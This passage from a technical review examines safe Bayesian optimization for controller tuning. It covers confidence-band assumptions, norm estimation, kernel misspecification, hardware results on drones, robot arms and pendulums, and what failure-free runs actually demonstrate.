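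Measurements can't replace this knowledge, since a finite number of them gives only a lower limit on the norm. In the running example, exact values of 1 at x = 0 and x = 0.3 show that the norm is at least 1.01. If f falls to −1 at x = 0.6, its norm is at least 16. The learner could discover this only by measuring at 0.6, which is an unsafe trial.

### Unknown smoothness and honest bands

One could use the data to set the band's width, making it narrow if f turns out to be smooth and wide if rough. Statisticians call a band honest if it has the stated coverage for every function in a given class once the sample size passes a threshold that is the same for all of them. The question is whether an honest band can adapt its width in this way.

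*Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016) describes a theorem Low proved in 1997 about confidence intervals for the height of a probability density at a single point. In general, an honest interval cannot be narrower, on average, than a fixed-length interval designed for the roughest densities in the class. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* shows that the same holds in regression, where the task is to fit a function to noisy measurements.

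For example, suppose we measure each of 100 settings once, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. If f is known to be constant, averaging the readings gives a 99% interval 0.05 wide. Now suppose f may also dip by 0.1 at one unknown setting. The dip shifts one reading by one standard deviation, which noise often does too, so a band that covers the dipping functions with 99% probability must often include the dip even when f is flat. At any given setting, the band must be at least 0.1 wide in about 60% of samples, twice the width needed when f is known to be constant.

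*Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) calls such functions deceptive because they appear smoother than they are. The usual way round Low's theorem is to assume that f is not deceptive. For regression, *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) proves that honest adaptive bands exist only after one removes the rough functions too close to the smooth ones. The 2011 paper assumes self-similarity, which roughly means that the function's behaviour at coarse scales reveals how rough it is at fine scales. A construction in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) needs a known bound B on the size of the functions, so the engineer still has to assume the constant they hoped to avoid.

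Two weaker guarantees are available, but neither helps a safe learner. Some adaptive bands are eventually valid for every f, but the sample size required depends on f, so nobody can tell after 20 trials whether the band is valid yet. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* proposes covering only the main features of f, which may not include a narrow dip below the safety threshold.

The statistician in these theorems can measure f anywhere, but a safe learner has data only from its safe set, so it knows even less about how rough f is at the points outside that set whose safety it must judge.

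### Wrong inputs in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues report that all earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its variants they know of replaced the proven β with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. To test such a band, they generated 100 functions with norm 10 from a squared exponential kernel and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. They used the correct kernel and set β to 2. On average, the band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of the data sets.

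The misses were spread unevenly across functions. The number of misses per function had a mean of 2,727 and a standard deviation of 3,882, which is close to the largest possible with that mean. So the band must have missed some functions almost every time and others almost never. Someone who had tested β = 2 on only a few of the functions it almost never missed would have had no warning of the problem.

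A band can miss f without causing an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They again used 100 functions of one parameter with norm 10, and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. They set the threshold h slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and picked the starting point at random from the safe region around the maximum. They gave every version a valid Lipschitz constant. Three versions used the proven formula for β with δ = 0.01 and different values of B, and a fourth used β = 2. The fifth, LoSBO, certifies trials using only the Lipschitz constant and a noise limit.

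| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (true) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is the position of the recommended setting on a scale from the threshold (0%) to the maximum of f (100%).

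With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate across the 100 functions is 0.86%, below the 1% that δ = 0.01 permits. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, and on the worst one SafeOpt failed in 13.38% of runs. An engineer who saw only the average would accept this bound, even if their machine's function were the worst one.

With the true B there was no violation in a million runs, although the theorem would have allowed 10,000. Because the method was this conservative, 30% of the runs never left the starting point. Final performance fell only moderately because the starting points were on the same hill as the maximum, so a run that stayed put could still score well. With a poor but safe initial controller, staying put would reduce performance more.

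### Failing or standing still

The running example shows how a higher B stops the learner. After one measurement, β is B plus 3.72, and the first step shrinks as B grows:

| B | β | Furthest trial allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.72 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 5.72 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 7.72 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 9.72 | 0.02 |
| above 6.2 | above 9.95 | none |

Above 6.2, the band cannot certify even the seed. The learner can repeat the seed trial to narrow the band there, but each repetition uses one of its few trials.

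Choosing a very high B is therefore no solution, and Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can say what "very high" would mean for a quantity without a practical interpretation. SafeOpt may well have a value between 2.5 and 10 at which it hardly ever fails on these functions and usually gets started, but finding it would take many runs and some failures, which only a simulation allows. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt and its relatives, as people use them in practice, behave cautiously but do not enforce a hard constraint.

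No version beats LoSBO on any of these measures, but the test conditions favored LoSBO over SafeOpt. LoSBO always received a valid Lipschitz constant, computed from the function itself, and a noise limit twice as large as necessary. No test gave it a Lipschitz constant that was too low, which is the mistake corresponding to B = 2.5.

### The length scale matters more than the kernel

Fiedler and colleagues also tested SafeOpt with B still at 10 but the wrong kernel for the GP. When the length scale of a Matérn kernel was four times too long, SafeOpt violated the constraint in 12.57% of all runs. They also report 943 violations in 10,000 runs, or 9.43%, for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because the worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average, but both are far above the permitted 1%.

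The longer length scale explains the violations, because it changes the norm of every function. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5 and one parameter, quadrupling the length scale can multiply the norm by up to 8. A function with a norm of 10 under the right kernel may have a norm of 80 under the wrong one, which would make B = 10 far too low. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, because a length scale five times too short can raise the norm by a factor of at most 2.2. In that test, Fiedler and colleagues mention no violations, only that both SafeOpt and LoSBO found worse settings.

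In the third test, the functions came from a Matérn kernel and the model used a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale. These functions have infinite norm under the model's kernel, so the safety theorem did not apply. The results still looked much the same as with the correct kernel. A false assumption can be harmless if the posterior standard deviations are still about the right size, and the length scale affects them more than the kernel family does.

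### Estimating the norm from the trials

Several proposals replace the guess for B with an estimate. *PACSBO* starts from the norm of the posterior mean, which rises towards the norm of f as measurements accumulate. A neural network, trained on simulated functions with known norms, predicts the value it will reach. As a check, the algorithm generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise, and requires B to exceed their average norm by a statistical margin. In one example with a true norm of 1, this minimum for B fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

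The theorem behind this check assumes that the average norm of infinitely many such random functions would be at least the norm of f. The user influences that average by choosing the range of the random coefficients, so this range takes the role of B. *PACSBO* notes that the assumption can fail, especially when f has a very large norm and there are few measurements. It also does not prove that the complete algorithm is safe.

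*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety proof and a different way to choose B. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions through the data, discards nearly 80 with the largest norms and sets B to the largest remaining norm. If the norm of f behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, it exceeds B with probability at most 10%, apart from a 1% chance that the random functions are unrepresentative. With δ = 0.01 for the noise, a run is then safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%.

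The step from one round to the whole run looks doubtful. The proof sets B to the lowest estimate so far, and each time the estimate falls, it may again fall too far. Suppose B first drops to a value that f exceeds with 10% probability. If f does not exceed it, B may later drop to a second value with the same 10% risk, which brings the total risk to 19%.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low only twice. However, they generated the test functions in much the same way as the random functions, and took measurements from across the whole range. A safe learner would have had to avoid the unsafe part, where a steep drop would show up.

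They acknowledge that their assumption puts a prior on f, so they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. Like a posterior cutoff, the 89% therefore refers to functions that resemble the ones the algorithm generates. Estimating the norm is still better than guessing it arbitrarily. In one simulation with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with B = 25. The algorithm with the estimated norm stayed safe and found the optimum.

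Part of that gain comes from using local norms. The algorithm places boxes of several sizes around each measured point and estimates a separate norm in each, so a steep drop far away no longer makes the learner cautious near the seed. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate how abrupt such a drop can be with a system whose state is multiplied by a constant at every step. The state settles if the constant is 0.9999 and grows without bound if it is 1.0001. Local norms help as long as the learner moves within smooth regions, but the estimate for a box that extends past the safe set still depends on how the random functions behave outside that set.

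### Estimating the norm where trials are harmless

Wenzel and colleagues avoid the prior by assuming much better data. They consider functions that one can evaluate anywhere, without noise and without risk. For such data the function s with the smallest norm that passes through all measured values satisfies

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

The first term on the right is computable. The second shrinks as the grid of measured points becomes finer, and for functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, it shrinks like a power of the grid spacing. One can therefore compute ‖s‖² on successively finer grids, fit a curve of this form and find its limit. A second version sums bounds on the remaining steps to get an upper bound on the norm.

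The estimates are very accurate. For sin(2πx) under the roughest Matérn kernel, the true norm is 4.49880; the first version gives 4.49859 and the second 4.49873. Both are slightly too low, although the paper states that the second version always gave an upper bound. An error this small would hardly matter in practice, but it can occur because the theory describes the limit of infinitely fine grids, while the fit uses finitely many.

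The method needed up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. It does not yet work for the squared exponential kernel, and the grids become too large in higher dimensions. The main example is a control law for a chemical reactor, normally computed by solving an optimization problem at every step. Evaluating this function takes only computing time, so the grid does no harm. For a real machine, where a bad trial causes damage, an engineer could apply the method to a simulator and get a reliable norm for the simulator, but would still have to judge how far the machine differs from it.

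### Sampling the noise

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* addresses the assumption about noise but not the one about the norm. The user supplies a noise distribution that a computer can sample. In each round, the algorithm draws noise values from it (71 in the first round with the paper's settings) and uses the largest absolute value as the limit for that round's error. β is B plus a term proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared limits from all rounds.

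This works for heavy tails and for noise that varies with the setting, but it gives up most of the benefit of averaging. If every limit is 0.1, the noise part of β grows in proportion to √t, while σ at a repeated trial shrinks like 1/√t, so the band there stops narrowing at about 0.1 on each side, however often the learner repeats the trial. The paper does not prove that β grows slowly enough for the algorithm to finish. The guarantee also allows each round's noise a 10% chance of exceeding its limit, without adding up these chances over the run. This is less serious than it sounds, because only the sum of the squares has to be large enough, and the largest of 71 sampled errors is usually well above a typical one.

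The paper's comparison with ordinary bounds is less convincing. It uses heavy-tailed noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 times the setting's distance from zero, and the ordinary algorithm makes unsafe trials. But that algorithm ran with a noise level of R = 0.00001, which is far too small almost everywhere. The test therefore mainly shows the effect of a wrong noise level, and the algorithm would probably have made unsafe trials with normal noise too.

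### Unknown length scales

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) computes a confidence region for the kernel's parameters, including the length scale, and derives an error bound that holds for every value in that region. A trial therefore has to be safe under every plausible kernel as well as every plausible function. The user doesn't have to set limits on the length scale beforehand. In regression tests, the bound did better than the bands from an ordinary GP and from one that averages over the kernel parameters.

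The method covers stationary kernels, which use the same length scale everywhere. Data from a flat region around the seed may therefore still exclude the short length scales that a steeper region requires. Low's theorem implies that this risk cannot be eliminated. Data can justify excluding short length scales from the plausible region only under an assumption that rules out deceptive functions.

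### Accepting some violations

The last proposal gives up the requirement that no trial may be unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) limits the fraction of unsafe trials instead. Online conformal prediction corrects a model's error bars by watching how often they fail. In its simplest form, the learner records eₜ = 1 if trial t was unsafe and eₜ = 0 if it was safe, and then updates

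βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + c(eₜ − α),

where α is the fraction of unsafe trials that the user accepts and c sets the size of the corrections. Each failure raises β a lot, and each success lowers it a little. Adding up the updates over T trials gives

number of unsafe trials = αT + (βₜ₊₁ − β₁)/c, with t = T.

If the learner returns to the seed set whenever β is above some maximum, no violations can occur above that level, so β cannot rise much beyond it and the last term stays small. With α = 0.05, c = 2, a starting value of 2 and a maximum of 10, there are at most 9 unsafe trials in 100 and at most 54 in 1,000. The bound holds without a kernel, norm bound or Lipschitz constant, provided only that the seed trials are safe and the learner can tell afterwards whether a trial was unsafe.

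The weakness is that the correction comes only after a failure. As long as every trial is safe, β keeps falling, by 0.1 per trial in this example, and the learner takes greater risks until a trial fails or it has nothing left to explore. That may be acceptable for the drilling machine, whose operators can spare a few drill bits, but not for a robot that would not survive its first crash.

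## Results on robots and other machines

### The first robot

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, reported the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. SafeOpt tuned two gains of the controller that moves the drone in one horizontal direction. One gain sets how strongly the drone reacts to a position error, and the other sets how strongly it damps its speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and its score over five seconds fell with position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. The controller sent its commands to the manufacturer's onboard software. Nobody outside the company knew how that software worked, so the researchers could not calculate good gains from a model.

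Both gains could lie between −0.6 and 0.1, on a grid of 10,000 combinations. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included positive gains, which certainly crash the drone. The learner started with both gains at −0.4. This controller was stable but performed poorly, and lowering the gains further would have made it unstable. The safety threshold was slightly below the starting controller's score, because a threshold equal to that score would have left no margin for certifying neighbouring settings. (The printed formula has the threshold slightly above the starting score, apparently because of a sign error.)

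The GP had a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5 and a length scale of 0.05 for each gain, so the range of each gain was 14 length scales wide. β was set to 2, with no proof of coverage, and the learner certified trials with the band alone. Because it used no Lipschitz constant, it found potential expanders by adding an imaginary noise-free measurement at the upper edge of the band and checking whether the updated band would certify any new setting.

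In 30 trials, no setting fell below the threshold. The first three trials stayed close to the starting point, the next ones spread out across the safe region, and later ones clustered around the best settings. The final controller moved the drone to its new position quickly and smoothly. The paper shows this improvement in flight curves but doesn't quantify it. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have begun in the corner where both gains are 0.1, which is unstable.

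### A crash, and several constraints

The same group's next paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016; journal version 2023), describes a serious crash. The researchers gave the drone a more sophisticated controller, again with two parameters: a time constant, which sets how fast the drone should respond, and a damping ratio. The score was now the average tracking error alone. As before, a trial counted as safe if its score stayed above a threshold.

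Shorter time constants reduced the tracking error, so the learner certified values as low as 0.3, compared with 0.9 at the start. Such settings make the drone fly very aggressively and amplify the noise in its position measurements. It crashed, and the researchers stopped the experiment. The first score had included control effort, so it got worse gradually as the controller became too aggressive. The tracking error kept falling until shortly before the crash, so the measurements showed no sign of the danger. A function that changes so suddenly has a very large norm, or no finite norm.

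Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second safety function, 0.5 minus the drone's highest rate of rotation in radians per second. Fast rotation is an early warning because a drone that oscillates around its target rotates fast before it crashes. The new algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, models the score and each constraint separately and allows a trial only if every constraint's lower bound is at or above its threshold. It avoided the aggressive settings and tried higher damping instead, which allowed a slightly shorter time constant without breaking the limit. The margin was small throughout because the drone can hardly move one metre without rotating at 0.4 radians per second.

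The theorem for SafeOpt-MC covers all constraints jointly with a single δ. The proof treats the score and the q constraints as one function h(x, i), whose extra input i selects which of them it returns. A single confidence set for h therefore covers them all. Each round produces q + 1 measurements, so the information gain in β has to count all of them. The paper's formula for β comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan but has a factor of 4 where the original has √2. With the values used earlier to compare formulas (B = 2, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01), this raises β from 6.6 to 15. The larger factor does not harm safety, and the experiments did not use the formula. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant β roughly limits the failure probability for each trial instead of for the whole run.

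In a further test, the drone had to fly a circle of one-metre radius at one metre per second. The constraints were an average tracking error of at most 0.2 metres and the same limit on rotation, now about two axes. With the starting controller, the drone lagged behind its moving target and flew too small a circle. After tuning, it followed the circle closely, and no trial during the tuning broke a constraint.

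### Changing conditions

The best settings often depend on conditions the learner does not tune, such as a robot's speed or battery level. Berkenkamp and colleagues call such a condition a context and give it to the GP as an extra input. Measurements in one context then also provide information about similar contexts.

They used this to make the drone fly its circle faster. Starting from the data at 1 metre per second, they always chose the highest speed for which the learner had a certified setting. The kernel's length scale for speed was 0.25 metres per second. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5, the modelled function values have a correlation of 0.85 at speeds that differ by 0.1 metres per second, but only 0.03 at speeds that differ by 0.8. The learner therefore had to raise the speed gradually. It reached 1.8 metres per second without breaking a constraint, and any higher speed would have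 exceeded the limit on tracking error. The best settings were gentler at high speed, because the motors were already near their limits and aggressive corrections were unsafe.

The safety theorem still holds when contexts change, provided the learner already knows at least one safe setting for every context that occurs. In the experiment, the rule for choosing the speed ensured this. A drone cannot choose its context when its battery runs low in flight, and if its safe set for the new context is empty, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

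### Drives, legs and cars

Other groups took up these ideas. The rest of this subsection comes mostly from a September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues, which gives settings for some of the studies but not trial counts or the size of the improvements.

König and colleagues (2021) combined safe exploration with contexts, using β = 2, on a rotational drive, a motor that turns an axis to a required position. In a simulation of the drive, they also gave the GP the time of each measurement so that the learner could follow a slow drift in the axis's damping. König and colleagues published further work in 2023 and 2025 on precision motion systems, including some for the semiconductor industry. Widmer and colleagues (2023) used safe exploration to tune the gains of a model-based motion controller for a quadruped robot, with the gait parameters as the context. Holzapfel and colleagues (2024)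 returned to the quadrotor, but with dynamics that change during use. Their learner adapts when it detects a change and discards data that no longer apply.

The race car of Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) is the most instructive case because the learner violated its safety constraints. The settings were much the same as for the first quadrotor: β = 2, a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5, short length scales, and kernel parameters fixed before the first trial. Wischnewski and colleagues attributed the violations to wrong values of the kernel parameters. Much the same setup therefore worked on the quadrotor and failed on the car, and the engineers could not have predicted the failure from the setup alone.

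Users of safe methods usually fix the kernel parameters in advance instead of refitting them during the run. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that when the learner chooses its own data, the fitted parameters can be badly wrong, and the confidence band may then fail to contain the true function. Fixing the parameters avoids this problem, but the engineer has to know suitable values for a function that nobody has measured.

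Menn and colleagues (2024) tuned a car's steering controller with LoSBO, which relies on a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit for safety instead of the kernel. Stenger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that automatic tuning reduces the time and expertise engineers need to adapt a controller to a new vehicle. They suggest finding a Lipschitz constant by simulation or by testing how sensitive the results are to the settings, though a test on the machine itself can cover only settings already known to be safe.

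### A backup controller that can take over

None of these learners can reach a better controller that lies beyond a band of unsafe settings. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can. A robot takes time to fail, so a trial can be interrupted, which SafeOpt does not allow for. A falling pendulum, for example, passes through some positions from which a good controller can still catch it.

GoSafe therefore models safety as a function of both the controller settings and the state in which the controller takes over. It proceeds in three stages:

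1. From the normal starting state, it explores settings in the same way as SafeOpt.
2. It starts the robot in other states and finds out from which of them a certified controller keeps it safe.
3. It tries uncertified settings and monitors the robot. When the state approaches the border of the region mapped in stage 2, a certified backup controller takes over.

GoSafe can try a new setting even if it is unsafe under some functions in the confidence set, provided that at every moment some backup is safe under all of them. The predictive controllers in the section on reinforcement learning use the same idea when they require every plan to end where a known controller works. GoSafe needs no model of the dynamics, but it has to observe the state continuously, and it cannot help if a bad setting does damage immediately.

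If a trial ends without an intervention, its setting was safe, and the learner can start a new SafeOpt search around it. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best setting, to within a chosen accuracy, only if the robot can run that setting without leaving the mapped region. Otherwise the backup interrupts the trial.

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, the type of machine that Tokmak and colleagues used in 2026. They tuned two of the controller's four gains between 0 and 1. The arm and the rod each had to stay within 90 degrees of their target angles. The kernel was again Matérn with ν = 1.5, and its length scale for the gains was only 0.01. They report β = 3. In the paper's notation this would mean a band of √3 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations on each side, but Stenger and colleagues list the width as 3. The sensors reported the state 50 times per second, rather than the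 1,000 common in robotics, so the backup took over well before the arm or rod reached its limit.

In the first stage, GoSafe took 20 trials to find the best controller that SafeOpt could reach. The second stage took 100 more. In the third, the backup interrupted most trials, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region and a slightly better controller there. The rod never fell in several runs. GoSafe needed more than 100 additional trials for a small improvement, which is worthwhile only if trials are easy to run and a failure would do serious damage.

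For comparison, the researchers ran the common rule that multiplies the expected improvement by the probability of meeting the constraint. It found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. These failures show that the task contains many settings on which a less careful learner fails. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because this rule used a length scale ten times as long, which sped it up but also encouraged larger jumps.

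### GoSafeOpt and the robot arm

GoSafe's second stage becomes impractical for larger robots, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the combined number of settings and state variables. The stage also requires someone to place the robot in arbitrary states. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removed this stage by getting more information from each safe trial.

If a controller keeps a robot at least 10 centimetres from a wall during a whole trial, it is a safe backup for every state the robot passed through, because starting from any of those states would have produced the rest of the same movement. If the sensors record the state 250 times per second, a ten-second trial supplies 2,500 such states. The argument requires that the future depend only on the current state and the controller, and that safety depend on the worst moment of the trial. It would fail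 for a limit on a total, such as energy use, because the robot may have used most of the allowance before the backup takes over.

While the robot tries an uncertified setting, GoSafeOpt keeps comparing its current state x with the stored pairs of a backup controller a and a state z. The trial may continue as long as at least one pair satisfies

ℓ(a) ≥ L·(‖x − z‖ + Ξ),

where ℓ(a) is the lower bound on the backup's safety margin, L limits how fast that margin can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. With ℓ(a) = 0.3, L = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the robot may be up to 0.10 from the stored state. If the next measurement finds it outside that distance, it can be at most 0.15 away, and the backup still has a margin of at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.15 = 0. When no pair passes the test, the backup with the largest remaining margin takes over. With several constraints,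 the test has to hold for each of them. Under the usual assumptions and with the β of Chowdhury and Gopalan, every trial is then safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

Sukhija and colleagues first simulated a robot arm and tuned two parameters that a standard design method uses to calculate the controller's gains. In 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt never improved on the starting controller, which was already close to the best in its region. GoSafeOpt found several separate safe regions and did considerably better. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe, so about 4 in 4,000 failed. These failures occurred during ordinary SafeOpt steps in a newly found region, not during the trials with uncertified settings. Sukhija and colleagues suspect the constraint function is not smooth there.

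The hardware test used a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm, which had to move its hand along a path around a wall. The three tuned parameters scaled the arm's stiffness in three directions, each between 0 and 1.2 times a reference value, and all started at 0.6. In each of three runs of 50 trials, the learner began with 20 ordinary safe steps, tried up to five uncertified settings, and then returned to safe steps. It never violated the constraint on the distance from the wall. At least once, the arm moved towards the wall until a backup steered it away. The final controllers followed the path considerably better than those of SafeOptSwarm, a variant of SafeOpt for more parameters, which was also safe throughout.

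The experiments used a simplified schedule and shortcuts to save trials and computing time, but these complicate the theoretical analysis. It is unclear whether this task has separate safe regions. Even if it has only one, a successful jump can replace the many small steps SafeOpt would need to cross it.

### More than a few parameters

The robots above had two or three tuned parameters. Most of the hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, with or without safety constraints, also involved fewer than ten.

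Safe exploration is harder with many parameters because the number of grid points to compute grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and because a GP in many dimensions needs more data and more assumptions. Berkenkamp and colleagues name both problems in the 2016 quadrotor paper, and for the second they point to the difficulty of choosing a suitable prior. If each parameter has its own length scale, an engineer who tunes 20 parameters has to guess 20 length scales, and a single one that is much too long can cause an unsafe trial.

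Line search deals with the first difficulty. In each round, the learner considers only the settings on one line through a good setting, so a grid of 100 points is enough however many parameters there are. Kirschner and colleagues introduced a line-search method in 2019 and applied it to a free-electron laser, a large machine that produces intense X-ray pulses. One version estimates the direction in which performance improves fastest and searches along it. The safety test still uses the band from the full model, so it doesn't change. But the learner won't find a safe setting that lies off all the chosen lines, and it may settle on a local optimum. SafeOptSwarm, which Duivenvoorden and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead moves a swarm of candidate points through the safe set to find promising trials.

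Additive kernels address the second difficulty by assuming that f is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few parameters. Take two parameters and suppose that f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). Then

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0),

so three exact measurements determine the value at a fourth point, which the learner has never tried. Under an ordinary squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and length scale 1, the same three measurements leave a standard deviation of 0.63 at that point. With many parameters the saving is enormous.

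Assuming that parameters have additive effects is risky for controllers, because gains usually interact. A quadrotor may tolerate a fast response if the damping is high, and low damping if the response is slow, but crash if a fast response is combined with low damping. After separate trials of each change, an additive model would give a narrow confidence interval for the combination, and that interval could be wrong. An engineer who uses an additive kernel for safety needs a physical reason to believe the parameters do not interact, or has to model the interacting ones together.

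Engineers can also reduce the number of parameters before learning starts. In the simulated arm above, two parameters determined all the gains. Stenger and colleagues describe a 2018 study that used simulations of a walking robot to design a kernel that reduced the search from 50 parameters to 2. For safe exploration, the guarantee would then depend on whether the simulations correctly show which settings behave alike.

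HDSafeBO, an algorithm for problems with many parameters, relaxes the safety rule by treating a trial as safe if the upper edge of the band is above the threshold. The unanimity condition requires a trial to be safe under every function in the confidence set, whereas HDSafeBO requires only one such function. In the running example, the upper edge is positive everywhere after one measurement, so this rule alone would allow any trial on the line. The learner can still avoid regions where it has seen failures, which may be enough in a simulator or on a robust machine, but the argument that its first step into an unexplored region is safe no longer holds.

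### How common safe methods are

Stenger and colleagues searched the leading control and robotics venues, added papers they knew from elsewhere, and found 110 studies up to 2025 in which Bayesian optimization tuned a controller directly on hardware. Of these, 57 used the basic method without extensions, 10 handled unknown constraints that the learner may violate during the search, and 16 used safe exploration. The true number of safe studies is somewhat higher, because the list omits the robot arm study by Sukhija and colleagues and the steering study by Menn and colleagues, which the review discusses elsewhere.

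Sorting the 16 by the review's own categories shows where engineers use these methods:

| Type of machine | Studies reviewed | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Walking and other locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Cars and engines | 5 | 1 |
| Medical devices | 17 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

(A few studies appear in more than one category.)

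Almost half of the industrial studies used safe exploration, which fits the high cost of damaging a production machine or a particle accelerator. None of the 17 medical studies, which include work on exoskeletons, prostheses and nerve stimulation, used it. This is more surprising, because Sui and colleagues developed SafeOpt with patients in mind. In many such cases, engineers can probably limit the settings to a range known to be harmless, so they don't need an algorithm to find where the safe range ends.

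Settings vary little between studies. Most studies of safe exploration used a constant β, usually 2 or 3, and the most common kernel is a Matérn with ν = 1.5 and short length scales. Many report keeping the kernel parameters fixed throughout the run.

A short length scale can partly make up for a low β. In the running example with length scale 1, β = 2 allows a second trial up to 0.46 from the seed, compared with 0.14 for the band with proven coverage. If the engineer reduces the length scale to 0.25 and keeps β = 2, the limit shrinks to about 0.12, which makes the first step even more cautious than with the proven band. This may explain why β = 2 has worked on real machines more often than the theory suggests. It also means that we can't tell how cautious a learner was from β alone.

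### What a run without failures shows

When β is a guess, the safety theorem does not apply, and the record of trials has to provide the evidence. Suppose that every trial has the same independent chance p of being unsafe. The probability that n trials are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising coincidence, so the largest value of p that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is

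p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The same calculation works for whole runs, which is the unit that δ refers to. A run then counts as a failure if it contains at least one unsafe trial. Applied to the drone, the robot arm and the 2026 pendulum test of Tokmak and colleagues, it gives:

| Clean record | Trials | Highest plausible failure rate per trial | Runs | Highest plausible failure rate per run |
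|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first experiment | 30 | 9.5% | 1 | 95% |
| Robot arm, GoSafeOpt | 150 | 2.0% | 3 | 63% |
| Furuta pendulum, 2026 | 20 | 14% | 1 | 95% |

The actual rates may be far lower, but these records are not enough to show it. To support the claim that at most 1% of runs contain a failure, researchers would need 299 clean runs in a row. At 30 trials per run, that is almost 9,000 drone flights. Researchers can complete that many runs in simulation, as Fiedler and colleagues did with a million per method, but only for functions they already know.

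Even these limits are too favourable, because the trials in a run are not equally risky. Many repeat or refine settings well inside the safe region, where hardly any method would fail. Only trials in which the learner moves outwards really test the safety rule. If 10 of the drone's 30 trials were outward moves, the limit for those 10 would be 26%.

An experiment without failures is also weak evidence of safety if the task was easy, because even a method that ignores safety can avoid failures when it starts with a good controller in the middle of a wide safe region. Two of the studies address this. On the first quadrotor, an ordinary optimizer would have started with unstable settings, and on Baumann and colleagues' pendulum, the rival method failed 17 times in two runs. The robot arm study compared its method only with another safe method, so the results do not show how many failures an ordinary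 optimizer would have caused.

When researchers adjust the kernel until the learner behaves well and then report only the next run, they leave out some of the failures that happened along the way. An engineer with a new machine cannot safely tune the kernel by this kind of trial and error. Reports of these early failures would be valuable. The quadrotor crash described by Berkenkamp and colleagues, for example, led directly to the use of separate safety constraints.

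Researchers have not blamed any of the known failures on unusually bad measurement noise, the only risk that δ covers. The quadrotor crashed because tracking error was a poor measure of safety, the race car violated its constraints because its kernel parameters were wrong, and the simulated arm probably failed where its constraint function was not smooth. Repeating a successful run on the same machine would therefore reveal little about the larger risk of failures like these. Tests on different machines, with kernel parameters fixed in advance and an ordinary optimizer for comparison, would reveal more.
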